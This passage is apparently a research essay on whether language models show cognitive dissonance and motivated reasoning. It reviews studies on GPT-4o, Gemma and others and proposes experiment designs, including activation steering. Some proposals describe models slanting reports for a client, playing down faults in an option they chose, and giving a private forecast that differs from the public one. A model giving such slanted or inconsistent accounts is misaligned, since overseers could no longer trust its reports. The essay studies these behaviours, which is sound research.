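Lehr and colleagues accept that carry-over may explain some of this, since an essay full of praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. But they argue that carry-over can't explain the effect of choice, because a network that only continues the tone of earlier text should respond the same way whether or not it chose the essay. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and adjusting for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of the human sense of self, though they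 stress that this doesn't make it conscious.

The check on the essays makes it less likely that the model wrote more persuasive ones when it had a choice. The argument about carry-over is weaker, because the two conditions used different prompts and the prompt stays in the context window along with the essay. For instance, a model offered a choice may write down which essay it has picked, and that text could affect its ratings. The wording seems to have had a small effect even when the essay had nothing to do with Putin. After writing about the normal distribution, the model rated him about 0.1 standard deviations higher if the prompt had offered a choice.

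Obedience could also contribute. A researcher who says that favourable essays would be more useful may seem to want favourable ratings too. Lehr and colleagues asked for the model's "true perceptions" partly to prevent this, but a model can misjudge what a user wants even when asked for honesty.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times and added a version in which the user supplied the essay. The ratings followed the essay whether the user or the model had written it. A need to justify one's own behaviour can't explain a response to somebody else's essay, so carry-over looks sufficient to explain the basic effect.

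Cummins and colleagues also object to calling the context window a rival hypothesis, because they argue that any effect of a prompt on a language model, including an effect of choice, works through the context window. They add that small changes in wording or format can change a model's output dramatically, so a difference between two prompts is poor evidence of a self. Both points seem right. But they repeated only the study that didn't vary choice, so their experiment doesn't address the result that Lehr and colleagues rely on most. And although a supplied essay shifts the ratings, writing the essay could still add to that effect.

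In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the criticism. They also point out that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would be more informative than one that varied only one of them. If offering the model a choice widened the gap just as much when the user then supplied the essay as when the model wrote it, the wording of the offer would probably be responsible. If the offer widened the gap only when the model wrote the essay, the case for something like dissonance would be stronger.

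### Does choice matter in people?

The comparison also depends on what people do. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Two groups of students wrote arguments for an unpopular policy at their own university, usually a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one group that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other policies that a committee might look into.

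As intended, students who heard the reminder felt freer to refuse (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. Among students whose opinions were measured beforehand, those with a choice moved 1.00 points towards the policy, those without one moved 0.97, and those who wrote about something else moved 0.47. In the main comparison of opinions after the essay, the effect of choice was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had reported d = 2.40, with ten people in each group.

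Writing the essay changed people's opinions, but having a choice about it apparently made no difference. Vaidis and colleagues think that people may simply have persuaded themselves by coming up with arguments. The students who wrote for the unpopular policy felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those with a choice, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

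In GPT-4o, by contrast, offering a choice raised ratings after a favourable essay by d = 0.98. The model behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks, most of which discuss dissonance, than like the people in the largest experiment. It may have reproduced published accounts of dissonance rather than the way people actually respond. If choice makes no difference to people, a model that responds to choice isn't an analogue of them in this respect, whatever causes its response.

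Critics of the replication argue that the students without a choice still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) concede that these students felt freer than people in most earlier experiments. But they found nine earlier studies in which people without a choice had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted those results as support for the theory. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, none with more than 70 people per condition on average. The new replication had over a thousand. It makes the effect of choice a poor benchmark for a model, though, as Sleegers and colleagues say, it doesn't refute dissonance theory.

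There are also reasons to doubt that GPT-4o was recalling psychology papers. Ordinary writing is full of people who stand by their choices, so a model could learn the pattern from novels and advice columns. Models also often fail to reproduce published results. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, the four political experiments came from papers published between 2013 and 2016, early enough to be in the models' training data, but the models' answers mostly didn't match the published results.

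A good way to test for recall is to pick effects where the famous result and the best later evidence disagree. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* compares GPT-3.5 with original experiments and large replications. One original experiment tested whether reading about order in nature makes people more willing to pursue their goals. It found an effect of d = 0.49, but GPT-3.5 showed an effect of 0.06, much closer to the replication's −0.02.

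### Invented material

Researchers can also guard against recall by inventing the material. The cleaning-products company in So's study and the obscure authors in Xiao and Yu's didn't exist, so no model could have remembered facts about them. But a model might still recognize the type of experiment. If Lehr and colleagues had replaced Putin with an imaginary president, the task would still have been a one-sided essay followed by a rating scale, a familiar sequence in social psychology.

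Disguising the procedure would also help. For example, a coding agent could choose between two invented file formats, or be told to use one, and then write documentation recommending it. Later, during a routine review, it would read a report listing equally serious faults in both formats and say which faults are worth fixing. If it played down the faults in the format it had recommended, and did so more when it had chosen that format, recall of a famous experiment would be an unlikely explanation. Carry-over from the documentation would still be possible, so the researcher would also need a version in which someone else wrote it.

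Even a convincing result on new material wouldn't identify the mechanism. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemma 2 to simulate people according to three theories of attitude change. Festinger's theory holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. Aronson's theory limits this to conflicts that threaten people's view of themselves, especially as moral or competent. Bem's theory holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, without inner conflict. For each theory, the model answered a different series of questions before it acted.

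All three versions reproduced the classic human results, including those from Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. A plain version without these questions showed no attitude change in any of the experiments. Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. In early versions, every simulated person started somewhere like a local café, which didn't suit some of their personalities and caused dissonance before the experiment began.

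A human-like shift in attitudes is weak evidence for any particular mechanism if three different mechanisms can produce it, including one that involves no conflict to resolve. The plain version's failure also suggests that GPT-4o's behaviour may not be typical of language models, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Thaler's experiment with a model

Rational inference is especially hard to exclude, because a model often assigns low probability to the same evidence that its goal makes unwelcome. In a news experiment, Thaler dealt with this problem by asking people about a claim that each of them considered exactly 50% likely. A researcher could do the same with a model.

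Suppose a model reads a few pages about an invented chemical plant and has to judge how many near misses the plant had last year. The researcher asks fresh copies of the model whether the number is above 100, above 120 and so on, until they give an even chance that it is above some figure, say 140. In the prompt, a coin toss then assigns the model to advise either the plant's owner, who wants the number to be low, or a buyer negotiating a lower price, who wants it to be high.

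Next, the model receives a message that the number is greater than 140, or that it is less. The message comes from one of two sources, one always right and the other always wrong, with an equal chance of each. The model has to state the probability that the message came from the truthful source. If q is the probability that the model gives to the number being above 140, Bayes' rule gives:

P(truthful, given "greater") = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × (1 − q)) = q

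Since q is one half, the right answer is 50% for either message, whichever side the model advises. Suppose the model gives these answers instead:

| Model advises | Trust in "greater" | Trust in "less" |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer, who wants a high number | 60% | 46% |
| The owner, who wants a low number | 50% | 56% |

Favourable messages average 58% and unfavourable ones 48%, a bias of 10 points. The model also rates "greater" messages about 4 points higher than "less" messages overall. That difference might be an effect of the wording, and using both sides separates it from the effect of the goal.

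The formula also shows how easily the experiment could give a misleading result. Suppose that working for the buyer has already raised the model's estimate, so that it now assigns a 55% chance to the number being above 140. A model following Bayes' rule should then trust "greater" 55% and "less" 45%, which is also a gap of 10 points. The goal would have biased the model's estimate but not its judgement of the message.

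This is easier to check in a model than in a person. Just before the message arrives, the researcher can copy the whole conversation, ask one copy for q, and give the other the message, so that neither question can affect the answer to the other. If q has changed, the researcher can find a new halfway figure with the goal in place and use that instead.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a language model. The closest is probably Yongsatianchot and Marsella's work, which fixed the probability of a sports result and varied which team the character supported. The median design would rule out prior belief about the claim as an explanation, but it wouldn't rule out obedience, since an adviser might treat speaking up for its client as part of its role. A strong model might also treat the problem as an exercise in probability and calculate 50%. We would learn little from that answer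 about how the model handles a long and ambiguous set of documents.

### Opposite goals, identical evidence

Researchers can also use opposite goals in more realistic tasks by giving every copy of a model the same documents and changing only which conclusion would benefit its side. This tests whether the direction of the goal matters or whether any extra instruction would have the same effect. Opposite rewards led Howe and Carroll's models to opposite recommendations, and Yongsatianchot and Marsella's sports fans leaned the other way when their team was changed.

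Other experiments have come close. So's experiment compared a profit objective with a safety objective, but the safety objective left dismissals almost unchanged instead of reducing them. Cho and colleagues' instructions to defence lawyers and prosecutors differed in more than the side they were on. The cleanest version would assign the side by coin toss, state this in the prompt, and use the same wording for both sides apart from a name.

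Obedience could also explain such a result. To check, the researcher could ask for two estimates, one in a report to the client and one in a sealed forecast that only an independent auditor will read, after the client's business is over. An obedient model should slant the report but not the forecast. A person who has convinced herself would slant both, as debaters do when they come to believe the side they had to argue. Anthropic's private-note test on Mythos 5 used a similar principle.

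Imitation would remain a possible explanation, because the model could be playing an adviser who has fooled herself. To test this, the researcher could ask other copies of the model to predict what an adviser in this position would write in a sealed forecast. If the predictions match the model's own forecasts, the model may just be writing what it expects such a person to write. If the copies predict an honest forecast but the model gives a slanted one, imitation becomes a much less likely explanation.

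### Asking for accuracy before or after the evidence

Warning people that they will have to justify their judgement helps only if the warning comes before the evidence. Comparing a model's answers when the same warning comes before or after the evidence could help show whether a goal affects how the model reads the evidence or only how it answers.

One experiment could place an instruction to be accurate either before or after the evidence. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a later instruction can't change how the model first processes the evidence, although it can change how the model uses it afterwards. If a directional goal distorts that first processing, the early instruction should help more. If the model is only following instructions, the later one should work at least as well because it is the most recent.

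An early instruction may fail only because its effect fades with distance, as happened with reminders given to Mythos 5, and this complicates the comparison. The researcher would need to vary the length of the evidence and check whether the early instruction has less effect when the evidence is longer. The researcher should also give some copies of the model the accuracy instruction without any directional goal, to see whether the instruction makes the model more cautious about everything.

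A more direct test would be to have the model take notes on the evidence, then give only those notes to a copy with no goal. If the copy also leans towards the first model's side, the notes are already slanted. The model might have slanted them because it was following instructions to collect material for its client, so it should take the notes for the sealed forecast, not the report.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this timing effect in models with a directional goal. Pate and colleagues compared prompts encouraging accuracy with prompts encouraging partisanship, but that comparison can't show whether the same accuracy prompt works better before or after the evidence.

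### Showing a model its own answer

People remember what they have just said, so a psychologist can't easily find out how someone would judge new evidence if they had never committed to an answer. With a model, a researcher can find out by deleting its answer from the conversation.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 such questions. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictional second model whose answer and supposed accuracy they chose. They sometimes showed Gemma its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

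Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When it received advice that disagreed with its first answer, it changed 39.2% of the time with that answer visible and 85.0% of the time with it hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

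In an easier task, Gemma had to choose which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was correct, so it wasn't just copying the displayed answer. But it still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The weights and the question are the same whether or not the answer is visible, so the difference must come from the visible text rather than prior belief. This isolates the effect of carry-over from earlier text but doesn't rule it out as the explanation. Gemma may have been defending its own answer, or any answer in the conversation might have had the same effect. Showing the same answer under another model's name can distinguish these possibilities. A change of this kind made no detectable difference to how often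 Xiao and Yu's search agents persisted with failed work.

### Comparing a model with Bayes' rule

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how much the advice should have changed Gemma's confidence. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. With only two options:

P(Gemma's answer is right, given the disagreement) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

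If Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and then receives contrary advice, Bayes' rule requires it to lose about 17 points of confidence but keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence after contrary advice by an average of 2.58 times the required amount, which would take it from 80% to about 37% and make it switch. After advice that agreed with its answer, it changed its confidence by only about 1.1 times the required amount.

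Some of the switches were clearly unreasonable. Advice that is right half the time is worthless when there are two options, and Gemma was told in the prompt that 50% was random chance. Yet when its answer was hidden, it followed such advice more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. It may have treated the advice as relevant because the user mentioned it, as Tetlock and Boettger's students may have done with the facts about tennis.

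The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, on a scale where 1 is complete certainty:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When Gemma could see its answer and the advice disagreed with it, its final confidence was only slightly too high because two errors nearly cancelled out. Seeing the answer had raised its confidence too much, and the advice had then lowered it too much. A test that measured only final confidence would have missed both errors. After allowing for the initial boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma reacted to contrary advice about twice as strongly as it should have.

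Gemma's overreaction to disagreement is nearly the opposite of motivated reasoning, in which people usually discount evidence against a conclusion they favour. But Gemma had no reason to favour any particular latitude for a Thai town, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do with a directional goal.

A version of the experiment that gives the model a goal should compare its responses to welcome and unwelcome advice with each other, as well as with Bayes' rule. Suppose contrary advice moves a model 2.9 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule when the advice suits its side, and 2.2 times as far when it doesn't. The model overreacts in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the unwelcome advice would conclude that the model was too open to it. The evidence for motivated reasoning is the difference between 2.9 and 2.2. This comparison would rule out a general weakness at probability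 as the explanation, but not obedience or imitation.

### Changing the goal inside the network

All of these experiments change what the model reads. To show that a goal inside the network causes the bias, researchers would have to change the goal itself and test whether the model's judgements of evidence also change.

Most existing work on model internals reports only correlations. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could often predict a switch to the hinted answer, but they didn't show what caused it. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) had four models rate health claims and then presented each model with a contrary claim. It varied the source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial.

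Qi and Lerman could compare changes of opinion with the model's internal uncertainty in two models. In Qwen, the size of the change correlated with the gap between the model's stated confidence and the certainty in its output probabilities (r = 0.18). In Llama, it correlated with how much that certainty shifted under persuasion (r = 0.19). Each correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and both concern uncertainty rather than goals. Qi and Lerman say that a causal claim would require interventions on internal representations, which they leave to future work.

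Such an intervention could start with many pairs of prompts that differ only in which side the model works for. The average difference between the activations they produce is a direction that may represent the goal. The researcher would then add this direction to the activations while the model rates the methods of one study at a time. The prompt would mention no side and ask for no verdict. If the direction represents a goal that biases judgement, adding it should raise the ratings of studies that favour one side and lower those of studies that favour the other. Subtracting it should do the reverse. Equally large changes in random directions should not produce this pattern.

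Cox and colleagues used similar methods, but they steered the answer itself and kept steering until the model had given it. Asking the model only to rate the study's methods would partly avoid this problem, because it would have no conclusion to justify. Nobody seems to have published this test with a directional goal.

The direction might represent something simpler than a goal, such as the client's name or a generally favourable tone. The researcher could check this by finding the direction with prompts about one company, then testing it on studies about another, with the goal described in different words. Howe and Carroll's models would provide a harder test, because their goals came from training. A direction that separates the model rewarded for quick payoffs from the one rewarded for later payoffs should change how the original model judges evidence about saving and spending, even when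 the prompt favours neither.

A positive result would make simple obedience and carry-over much less likely explanations, but imitation could still explain it. The network might represent the goal of a character it is playing, and that goal might bias how the character judges evidence. This would fit the definition of a functional analogue, though perhaps only while the model plays that character.
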